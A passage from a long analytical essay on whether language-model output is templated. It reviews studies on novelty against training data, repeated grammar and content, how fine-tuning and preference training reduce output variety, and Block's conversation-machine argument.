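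novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

where d is a passage in the corpus and cos is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. An output is novel if even the closest passage in the corpus is far from it.

Davydov and colleagues compared text from SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining data, with the data the models were trained on. For each output, they retrieved the 100 closest training passages and compared them with the output in chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. They then divided each chunk's similarity to its nearest match by the median for human text from outside the corpus. For example, if the human median is 0.60 and a model's chunk has a similarity of 0.72, the chunk's score is 0.72 / 0.60 = 1.2. A score above 1 means that the model's text is closer to the training data than new human text typically is.

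When the small models SmolLM and SmolLM2 continued the openings of Reddit posts and scientific papers, they wrote text about as far from their training data as people did. SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more. Both scored higher without an opening to continue. Correct solutions to school maths problems scored higher than correct answers to general questions, probably because there are few ways to write out a short calculation.

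Davydov and colleagues also report that instruction tuning made the models' answers more novel, even when they counted only correct answers. But some of that gain may come from mistakes that were counted as correct. In one of their examples, the base version of SmolLM2 was asked what happens if you swallow gum. It said that swallowing gum is not harmful, and scored 4.88. The tuned version warned that gum "can cause a blockage in your digestive system", and scored 0.51, where a lower score means a more novel answer. The study counts both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that the gum will pass through, so the more novel answer is less accurate.

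### Recurring grammar

Shaib and colleagues' 2024 template counts are the most direct evidence for premise 1. They had nine models summarise film reviews, medical studies and news articles, and took samples of 500 texts. The table gives their results for six-tag templates, which they identified separately for each source of text.

| | Film reviews | Medical studies | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries with a template | 46.4% | 83.3% | 36.0% |
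| Source texts with a template | 29.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Model summaries with a template (range) | 89–100% | 67–100% | 83–97% |
| Templates per 100 words, human summaries | 4.0 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Templates per 100 words, model summaries (range) | 4.1–15.1 | 1.1–5.2 | 2.4–4.2 |

Shaib and colleagues emphasise the film reviews, where about 95% of model summaries contained a template, compared with 38% of human texts (the average of the human summaries and the source reviews). The gap depends on the genre, as the other two columns show. Medical reviews follow a set format, and three of the models used templates in a smaller share of them than people did. The news articles contained templates more often than any model's summaries of them, presumably because the articles are longer.

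Length may also explain much of the gap for film reviews. OLMo, Mistral and GPT-4o used 4.1 to 4.3 templates per 100 words, close to the human figure of 4.0, but Llama-3-70B used 15.1. On news, every model used more templates per word than people did. On medical reviews, seven of the nine models used fewer.

A text may contain templates and still consist mostly of other wording. GPT-4o's film summaries have 4.1 templates per 100 words, and each template is six words long, so templates cover at most about a quarter of the text. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about a quarter for the human summaries and about 90% for Llama-3-70B's. These figures count only the most frequent patterns, so a longer list would cover more of the text in all three cases.

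Shaib and colleagues also ran the tag sequences through a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive sequences more. On all three tasks, every model's tags compressed further than those of the human summaries. Text length can also affect this measure, but the result is evidence that these models tend to repeat sentence patterns more than people do.

More random sampling did little to reduce OLMo's use of templates. Across a range of temperatures and similar settings, between 95.8% and 97.8% of its film summaries contained one. Sampling has a larger effect on how often words are repeated. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. The ratio was 0.71 for OLMo's training data. For OLMo's own text, it was 0.57 when software sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities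 and 0.32 when it always chose the most likely token.

The template study used part-of-speech tags, which are coarse. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) used a detailed formal grammar of English that identifies each construction in a sentence. They gave models the headlines and first three words of New York Times articles and compared the resulting opening paragraphs with the published ones. They measured grammatical variety partly with the Shannon index, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of construction i. A writer who uses four constructions equally often scores 1.39, while one who uses the first 70% of the time and the others 10% each scores 0.94. The journalists scored higher than every model, so the difference in variety also appears with a finer tool and in another genre.

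### The 75% figure

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the source of OLMo's templates. They found 75% of the templates in their list of 50,000 common sequences from the model's pretraining data, compared with 34% of non-template sequences. They conclude that the model learned most of its templates in pretraining.

That conclusion may well be right, but the comparison is uneven because a sequence counts as a template only if it is frequent in the output, and grammar makes many of the same sequences frequent in any body of English. In the pretraining sample, the median template ranked about 338th by frequency and the median non-template 9,651st. We would expect a similar gap from any writer of normal English.

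A better test would take the most frequent sequences in human-written text and look them up in the same list. If about three quarters of them were there, OLMo's 75% would not indicate unusual dependence on its training data. The paper's abstract seems to report such a test, giving a figure of 35% for "human-authored text", but the body describes the baseline as randomly sampled sequences that are not templates. If the body is correct, the study has no human comparison for the 75%.

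The 75% is best read as evidence that the sentence patterns OLMo uses most are also common in its training data. The remaining 25% aren't necessarily new, because the list leaves out rarer sequences, which could still occur many times in the 10-billion-token sample.

### Kinds of content

Two texts can do the same thing without sharing phrases or sentence patterns. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, using maths problems and comments on student essays. The human-written texts were 1,477 problems from a school curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 teachers. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote problems and comments for the same course units and essays.

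Model outputs resembled one another more than human ones did. For maths problems, a measure of overlapping word sequences was 73% to 136% higher for the models, and similarity of meaning was 41% to 112% higher. For essay comments, word overlap was 45% to 98% higher and similarity of meaning 27% to 50% higher. The models' outputs were still more alike when Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with names, numbers and quotations replaced by labels, so that a problem about Jada's 12 apples would look the same as one about Omar's 15.

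They also classified what each problem asks the student to do. "Solve 3x + 5 = 20 for x" is a computing task, while explaining another student's mistake is an analysing task. Computing tasks made up about 49% of the human-written problems and 81% of the models', and analysing tasks made up less than 1% of the models'. In the essay comments too, the most common human choice was more common in the models' output. Direct corrections appeared in 25% of the teachers' comments and 56% of the models'.

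Asking models for variety increased the surface variety of their problems more than the variety of task types. When Tan and colleagues asked for 20 problems at once that reflected diverse teaching values, Gemini's problems became about as varied as the human ones in wording and meaning, even with names and numbers masked. But across the models, such prompts reduced the share of computing tasks only from 81% to 64%.

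The comparison favors the humans. Curriculum writers can see the problems they have already written and plan the next ones to be different, while the models, when prompted directly, wrote each problem without seeing the others. The essay comments came from 61 people with different habits, while each model is a single source. One teacher who had to write a problem a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, might also produce mostly computing tasks. The results are good evidence of what schools would get if they all prompted the same model directly, but weaker evidence that a model has a narrower range than an individual teacher.

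The narrowing may also affect factual content. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites a study by Wright and colleagues from the same year in which 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than simple web searches did. A web search also draws on many authors, so the comparison is again between one source and many.

### Whether newer models are more varied

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 100 open-ended questions from real users and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects. The researchers measured the distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models of about the same age. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the unusual uses, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the users' questions.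 The trend was downward in all 1,000 random selections of models the researchers tried.

Patel and colleagues found that different companies' models increasingly give similar answers. They suggest that models are becoming less creative, which is a broader claim than their data support. They collected one answer per model for each prompt, so they could not tell whether any single model had become more repetitive. They also had no human answers for comparison.

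Other evidence on the trend is mixed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) covers 105 models that gave one-word answers in categories such as languages and dances. Among six major developers' models, newer releases tended to give more predictable answers, with a correlation of −0.27. Separating small models from large ones reduced the correlation to −0.12, which could easily be chance. A newer release can also be less predictable than an older one. One version of DeepSeek's V3 gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, while the later V3.2 did so in only 7.

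Gude and colleagues found that newer models used a narrower range of constructions and word types than older ones. The older models even used more varied word types than the journalists. But the older models were base models that continued the text, while the newer ones were instruction-tuned models that were asked for a paragraph of several sentences, so the difference could come from the tuning or the prompt rather than the models' age. The study included no models from after 2024.

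How repetitive model text appears can also depend on how researchers account for length. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares models from 2024 and 2026 and finds that the newer ones use larger vocabularies but write much longer answers. The newer models look more varied when researchers count different words, but dividing that count by the total number of words tends to favor terse older models such as GPT-3.5, because any writer repeats more words in a longer text.

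*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites work by Shypula and colleagues showing that a model's outputs can become less diverse overall without the good ones becoming less diverse. For example, a model that stops giving nonsensical answers has a smaller range of outputs but hasn't lost any useful ones.

### Whether the measures track originality

Premise 1 matters to the larger argument because people take stock material as a sign that a text is unoriginal. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether n-gram novelty measures originality. They had 26 professional writers read New Yorker fiction and passages that models had written from summaries of the same stories. The writers gave 8,618 judgments of individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it seemed original, made sense by itself and fitted its context.

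An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. But about 91% of judgments in the most novel quarter of expressions were not "creative". That is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because creative expressions were rare at all levels of novelty, and the writers found only 7% of the expressions selected for them original. Stronger evidence is that about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", from a human author. A writer also judged GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" out of place, although it was highly novel.

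In text from the open models OLMo and OLMo-2, expressions with more novel wording were less likely to fit their context. The human passages showed no such relationship. Some of the apparent novelty in a model's text may therefore be error, as in the swallowed gum example.

The writers also judged the models' expressions creative less often. The odds of that judgment were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors, and results for the open models were similar. This is evidence of a real gap in typical output, though GPT-5 and Claude contributed only five passages each and the human authors had published in one of the most selective fiction magazines.

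*GENIE* (2026) describes a different way to check novelty measures. For 100 model-written stories, the researchers made edited versions that changed one element, such as the plot or the setting, and paraphrases that changed only the wording. A measure of new content should respond to the edits but not to the paraphrases. The table shows how many standard deviations each measure moved.

| Measure | New plot | New setting | Paraphrase |
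|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Compression ratio (of words) | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Distance between embeddings | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The Creativity Index and the compression ratio responded most to paraphrasing, so a writer could raise either score by rewording an old story. The distance between embeddings did better. It responded weakly enough to paraphrases to pass the researchers' statistical test, but a paraphrase still changed it more than a new plot did. That is a reason for caution about the results of Patel and colleagues, which rest entirely on such distances. Tan and colleagues' classification of tasks doesn't have this weakness.

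GENIE itself uses a language model to answer questions about each story, such as where it takes place, and compares the answers with those for thousands of other model-written stories. It did well on this test, but so far the researchers have applied it only to fiction. It also measures how a story differs from other models' stories, so it doesn't show whether the training data contain a similar story.

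### What premise 1 can claim

If premise 1 means that most model text is copied word for word, it is false. The models that Aerni and colleagues tested did reproduce more web text than people doing similar tasks, which a defender of the premise can cite. The evidence on similarity of meaning comes from small models. When they have some context to continue, their text is about as close in meaning to the training data as new human writing is.

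Most model summaries contain a common sentence pattern, but so do most human-written medical reviews, so it is more useful to compare how much the sentences vary. Models usually vary their sentences less than people do, by an amount that depends on the model and the genre. The evidence for templating is stronger for content than for grammar. When prompted in the ordinary way, models produce the most common kinds of problem and comment much more often than a group of teachers does, and changes in wording do not explain the difference.

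These studies support no claim about how models solve problems, because none of them examined it. Tan and colleagues classified the problems that models set for students. A model could set the same routine exercise repeatedly and still solve a hard problem in an unusual way.

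## What supervised fine-tuning contributes

Most of the text in these studies came from chatbots, which developers train further after pretraining. A base model seldom opens with "Great question!" or closes by offering more help, so supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a plausible source of these formulas. If so, they are mainly evidence about the examples that developers chose, and much weaker evidence about what the underlying model can do.

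### The loss and the example responses

SFT applies the same kind of penalty as pretraining, but only to the example responses. For a prompt x with the response y₁, …, yₙ, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The supervised fine-tuning loss adds up the negative log-probability of each response token, given the prompt and the response so far. Suppose 90% of the example responses open with "Great question!" and the model uses that opening with probability q. If we treat the opening as a single choice, its average loss is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q). This is 2.08 at q = 0.1 and falls to its minimum of 0.33 at q = 0.9, so training pushes the model to use the opening as often as the examples do.

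Supervised fine-tuning makes the openings used in its examples more likely. Probabilities add up to 1, so other openings become less likely, including those that would serve just as well. The loss has no term that protects good answers missing from the examples, and a fine-tuning set usually gives only one response per prompt. If the only metaphor for time in the set is a river, the loss falls as the model shifts probability to the river from every other metaphor.

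By the same logic, varied examples should produce varied answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) studied this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* using the probability that two independent answers to one prompt are the same, C = Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. Four equally likely answers give C = 0.25, while four answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give C = 0.52. They prove that C for the model and C for the data differ by at most √K, where K is the model's average penalty on such data minus the lowest possible penalty. If K is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1.

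They then fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three social surveys. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the models typically repeated 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers in the human data. With enough examples, all four models came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out too repetitive and others too varied, and SFT moved both kinds towards the human level. Matching the spread of answers to a survey question is easier than matching the spread of possible essays, but the result shows that SFT doesn't necessarily make a model repetitive.

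The early instruction datasets were not very varied. For FLAN (2021), Google researchers took 62 existing language datasets and wrote ten templates by hand for each, to turn the entries into instructions. An invented example is "Is this review positive or negative? [review]". For Alpaca (2023), a Stanford team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples, so one model was trained to imitate another's outputs. Developers did teach with templates in these cases. But the FLAN researchers also held back whole types of task, and the fine-tuned model generally improved on those too, so it had learned something more general than the templates in its training set.

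The choice of examples still seems to matter in newer models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through their training stages. On 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct version learned from about as many examples, drawn from a wider range of sources. Six other models went straight from pretraining to RL. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

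| Version | SFT | Preference optimization | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large drop in the Think version's variety to its having only two teachers. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model. Both versions ended up with about the same variety because preference optimization removed more from the Instruct version.

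Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format.

### Two accounts of a favourite metaphor

If a chatbot keeps comparing time to a river, it may have learned the comparison during supervised fine-tuning, or the base model may already have tended to produce it and fine-tuning may only have made that tendency easier to notice.

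An example with invented numbers shows how the second account works. Given the text "Write a metaphor about time," a base model might continue with more homework questions or a forum discussion. It writes a one-line metaphor only 5% of the time, and half of those metaphors are "time is a river," which therefore appears in 2.5% of all continuations. Suppose SFT raises the chance of a one-line metaphor to 100% without changing how often that metaphor is "time is a river." The phrase then appears in 50% of continuations.

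The chance that two independent continuations both use the river rises even more, from about 0.06% to 25%. A researcher who compared the model before and after SFT would see variety collapse and might blame the examples. To find out whether SFT taught the model to use the river, we have to hold the format fixed and check whether SFT changed the 0.5 probability.

### Similarity after each training stage

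In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that SFT reveals and amplifies preferences the base model already has. They began with two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, another open family from the Allen Institute. After every training stage, they collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions. The table gives the average cosine similarity between embeddings of answers to the same question.

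| Model | After SFT | After preference optimization | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already similar after SFT, before any preference training. The questions with the most uniform answers at that stage tended to have the most uniform answers later. In the paper's sample answers, all four models compare time to a river at all three stages.

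Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases as modest, which is fair for OLMo but less so for Tülu. Preference optimization reduced the distance between answers (1 minus their similarity) by 13% to 15% in the OLMo models and by about a third in the Tülu models.

The table also doesn't show how much similarity SFT added, because it has no column for the base models. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers tested them separately. The 100 questions come from a set already known to draw similar answers, so the figures probably overstate how similar answers to an ordinary open-ended question would be.

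### Teaching a model an unlikely metaphor

To test whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or reveals what it could already do, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 950 examples from LIMA, a small hand-picked dataset that contains no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the vehicle is what the topic is compared to. None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and the researchers excluded vehicles that might influence the results.

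They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. For most topics, one metaphor was clearly the most common, such as a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia or a shadow for doubt. On average, the most common metaphor appeared in 39% of the answers. The fine-tuning data contained no matching examples that could explain this. But the 30 added metaphors came from Claude, so they may have passed on some of a chatbot's preferences.

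In the next experiment, the researchers added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's existing favourite vehicle, that vehicle's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common vehicle, that vehicle still appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. The researchers also tried deliberately implausible food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", but the model never used any of the foods.

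Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. In their own experiment, the model started comparing time to a sandwich once the training data contained five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor. Seven copies are about 0.7% of the dataset. Commercial fine-tuning sets can contain millions of examples, and a phrase like "I hope this helps" could easily appear in thousands of them. The experiment is better evidence that SFT needs more repetition to teach outputs that are unlikely under the base model.

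The researchers reply that even one copy in the fine-tuning data is a lot, since models converge on many answers that never appear there. That convergence is a good reason to doubt that SFT taught models to compare time to a river, but it doesn't show a limit on what SFT could teach.

Even a single food metaphor seems to have had some effect. In one version of the experiment, the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. After training with a metaphor that compared nostalgia to a cupcake, the model never mentioned cupcakes, but the share of its nostalgia metaphors that used a photograph fell from 79% to 32%. Some of this drop may be chance variation between training runs. If the effect is real, one odd example can make a model's most common metaphor less frequent even when the model never uses the new one.

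The 30 added metaphors taught the model to answer in the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]". When the researchers phrased the metaphors as "Like [vehicle], [topic] is…" instead, the model adopted that form and used much the same vehicles, though its favourites were less dominant. In this experiment, SFT supplied the fixed part of the template, and the model chose the vehicles mostly according to preferences it had learned in pretraining.

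### Base models that imitate an assistant

Fortier and colleagues also looked for these preferences in three base models without any SFT. The plainest prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The continuations compared time to a variety of things, from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same prompt, each model repeatedly gave certain comparisons, shown here with their share of the answers.

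| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Four words in the style of a chatbot made the base models write much more like chatbots. This is the best evidence in the paper that convergence doesn't require supervised fine-tuning.

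However, a base model's favourites depend on the prompt. Llama's favourites in the table match its favourites after SFT for only two of the five topics, time and doubt. In another test, the prompts began with three example metaphors. When the examples were very common, 82% of the time metaphors used a river and 17% a thief. When they were less conventional, the river fell to 27%, and 71% of the answers were spread over 26 other vehicles. A base model seems to contain many possible preferences, and SFT helps select which ones users see. "Reveal" is a slightly misleading word for this, since it suggests there was a single preference to find.

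The source of the base models' preferences is also uncertain. Recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output, and some developers include instruction-style examples in pretraining. Fortier and colleagues suggest that this may be why Qwen3 converged with less prompting. Some preferences that seem to come from human writing may therefore come from earlier chatbots, although the comparison of time to a river is much older and appears in Marcus Aurelius in the second century. Repeating the test on a base model from before ChatGPT would help separate the influence of human writing from that of chatbot output.

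### Greetings and sign-offs

Metaphors are part of an answer's content, but the formulas around that content, such as a greeting or a closing offer of help, may have a different source. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compares 18 models on 25 features of their answers. A score of 1 means that answers from different models differ no more than answers from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly paired answers. Meaning, measured with embeddings, scored 0.905. Formulaic openings (0.115) and formulaic closings (0.101) scored lowest.

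These two measures record only whether an answer has such a formula, not which one it uses. So the low scores mean that some models usually greet the user and others usually don't. The researchers followed OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through training and found that such differences became pronounced at SFT, and that the differences in openings and closings grew further in the later stages.

Chatbots from different developers open and close their answers in different ways. Each developer's fine-tuning examples seem a more likely source of these conventions than pretraining, because base models learn from broadly similar web text. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers had to give the base models three example answers to imitate, and so did not treat them as directly comparable with the later stages.

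The content of the answers moved in the opposite direction. The average distance in meaning between OLMo's answers and Tülu's fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after preference optimization and 0.164 after RL. Shared preferences from pretraining can't easily explain why the answers became more similar this late in training, though they could explain why two models give similar answers. Both models come from the same institute, so similar preference data may be part of the reason.

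### Preference data as a cause

Laura O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), by contrast, attributed the loss of variety in creative tasks mainly to the reward step of preference training. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 32B at different training stages by having each version continue 3,023 stories from The New Yorker. It measured how much the style varied from story to story, on a scale where the original endings score 1. The base model scored 6.03, and the score fell to 0.84 after SFT and 0.49 after preference optimization.

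The biggest drop in stylistic variety came at SFT, but the base model's style varied six times as much as that of the published authors, so much of what it lost may have been incoherence. The prompts also differed, since the base model received only the opening of the story, while the fine-tuned model and later versions were instructed to continue it. Li and colleagues also compared five continuations of the same opening. By this measure, the fine-tuned model kept 83% of the base model's variety, while the versions after it kept only 37% to 43%. Preference optimization therefore seems to have reduced variety among repeated answers to one prompt more than SFT did.

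Training changed the content too. A classifier labelled about 47% of the base model's sentences as expressing conflict, compared with 7.5% of the fully trained model's. The figure for the human authors was 20%. Li and colleagues ran the same test on stories from an amateur website and from writing workshops. These stories differ markedly in style from those in The New Yorker, but the fully trained model continued all three kinds in almost the same style.

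Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a mechanism for this kind of narrowing, which they call typicality bias. People tend to prefer familiar text, so the raters who compare responses may favour the more conventional one even if it is no better. The researchers write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p_base(y | x) + noise

where r_true is the response's real usefulness, p_base is its probability under a base model, and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the raters found the more probable response more helpful. They did. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

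Preference training balances this reward against a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. If several responses are equally useful, the best solution changes the base model's probabilities for them just as a sampling temperature of 1/γ would, where γ = 1 + α/β. For example, if the base model gives the metaphors of the river, the thief and a candle probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ = 3, the new probabilities are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Unlike a temperature setting, this change is part of the model's weights. It makes the most likely metaphor more dominant and adds no new ones, which fits what Fortier and colleagues found.

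It is less clear that α measures only a preference for the familiar. The two responses in each pair were equally correct, but one could still be clearer or better organised, and a base model may well give higher probability to well-organised text. Human preferences also can't be the direct cause of all the narrowing in OLMo 3, since some of its preference data came from GPT models acting as judges, though those models may have learned similar preferences from people.

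Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the source of one cliché. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five simple prompts such as "Tell me a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in about half, and "Elias" in more than a quarter. One of the models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so the researchers could search it for the same words.

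Hamilton and Mimno found the 11 words more often in training data from the later stages. One of the words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for preference optimization and 10.9% of those used for RL. The paper's abstract accordingly points to preference data. But the SFT data contained many more stories, and so more stories with these words (2,092, compared with 548 for preference optimization). "Elias" occurs about 53 times per million words in the stories from all three stages, but 2,428 times per million in the models' output. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data cannot explain the pattern.

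They suggest that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, which feature in many other training stories. That would leave Elias and his lighthouse among the safer options. The invented example of the river shows how this could work. A name can be rare in the training data as a whole but still likely when the model is writing a short, wholesome story with original characters. Hamilton and Mimno measured overall frequency, but frequency in that narrower context might explain more.

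### Default style and ability

All of this concerns what models write by default. The writer Gwern Branwen complained in 2023 that people were mistaking the blandness of tuned chatbots for a limit on what language models could write. A reader who had seen only ChatGPT's verse couldn't tell how much of its blandness came from tuning.

LIMA, the dataset that Fortier and colleagues used, comes from a 2023 study that tested how little SFT a model needs. Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight base model on only 1,000 examples. Human judges found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. A thousand examples can't contain the knowledge needed to answer a wide range of questions, so most of it must have come from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues concluded that SFT mainly teaches a model which style and format to use. If they are right, a chatbot's style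 should be a poor guide to its abilities.

In a more direct comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, the base version of OLMo 3 answered 56% of the school maths problems in GSM8K correctly on the first try, and the fully trained Think version answered 93%. With 16 tries per problem, every version solved between 94% and 97%. On these fairly easy problems, further training made the model much more reliable without greatly increasing the number it could solve. Less variety in a model's answers can even be a small disadvantage when it gets several tries. On HumanEval, the Think version scored higher than the Instruct version on the first try (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with 16 tries (95.7% to 98.2%).

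Prompting can also recover some of the lost variety. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a chatbot asked five separate times for a joke about coffee told the same one each time. When a single prompt asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the chatbot gave five different ones. Prompts of this kind made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

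The probabilities may not be the reason the technique helps, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that it works about as well as asking for many answers, and sometimes less well. A model that writes several answers in one reply has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. Either way, the model was able to produce the other jokes.

Some kinds of sameness are harder to remove. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that raising the temperature or telling models what to avoid did little to make their plots more diverse. The models may still be able to write other plots, but anyone who claims they can should be able to name a prompt that works.

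Tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the tuned models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's own. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the tuned models did little better than their base models, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its skill. So the style of a model's prose, whether polished or formulaic, is weak evidence of its ability.

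SFT and preference training may also remove abilities. Peter West and Christopher Potts (2025) found that base models beat their tuned versions at tasks that require unpredictability. Asked for a random number, tuned models chose 7 too often. They also became predictable in games such as rock-paper-scissors, and their poems were pleasant but less original. A tool that draws random numbers would solve the problem for the numbers and the games, so the loss there is in what the model can do without tools. No such tool exists for poetry, where it is harder to tell whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its default behavior.

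Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) found a clearer loss of performance. They trained models to play a card game in which the player combines four cards by arithmetic to reach 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained on worked examples did worse under the new rule than they had before that training, while models trained with RL improved. The worked examples seem to have taught a procedure with the old card values built in.

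FLAN's examples had the opposite effect, improving performance even on types of task left out of the training set. The difference is probably due to breadth, since FLAN covered dozens of datasets, while the card-playing models were trained on one game with one set of values. A model fine-tuned on a single procedure may well fill in a template and fail when the rules change.

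## Whether templated text shows a template-filling process

If training can change a model's phrasing much more than its abilities, the phrasing is unreliable evidence of how the model arrives at an answer. According to Premise 2, templated text shows a template-filling process, but very different processes can produce the same words.

### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that holds conversations without thinking. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type within an hour, keep those in which one party's replies all make sense, and record them on tape. When someone types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints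 its fourth sentence. Block suggests that the programmers could keep the replies consistent by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand. Aunt Bertha could produce the same transcript by thinking about each reply, so we can't tell from the transcript whether she or the machine wrote it.

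Block used the machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to his paper, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Premise 2 requires the text to reveal the process, so Block's example is a problem for it however we define intelligence. The example is also a problem for anyone who takes an original-sounding answer as proof of original thought.

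### Why a model can't be a table

Block knew that nobody could build his machine. He estimated, using some admittedly arbitrary numbers, that an hour of conversation allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible. The number of strings matters a great deal for a claim about real language models.

For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table with one entry for every 20-token prompt would need 50,000²⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most 20-token prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, a table of just the sensible ones would need 10⁴⁴ entries.

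The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 is too small to contain all of its training text. Gilestro points out in *The Mimicry Trap* that the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, while the text takes up perhaps 4 to 15 terabytes, 30 to 100 times as much. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, likewise says that training does not produce "a table of canned completions". A model can still contain particular passages, and Gilestro says this local memorisation remains a real concern.

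Templates with slots need far less storage than a lookup table. The template "What is the [property] of [thing]?" covers 100 million questions if each slot takes 10,000 fillers. Block thought that a hybrid machine, with a fairly small stock of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people in an hour's test, since most people would get bored and ramble. The size argument therefore rules out a lookup table but not templates.

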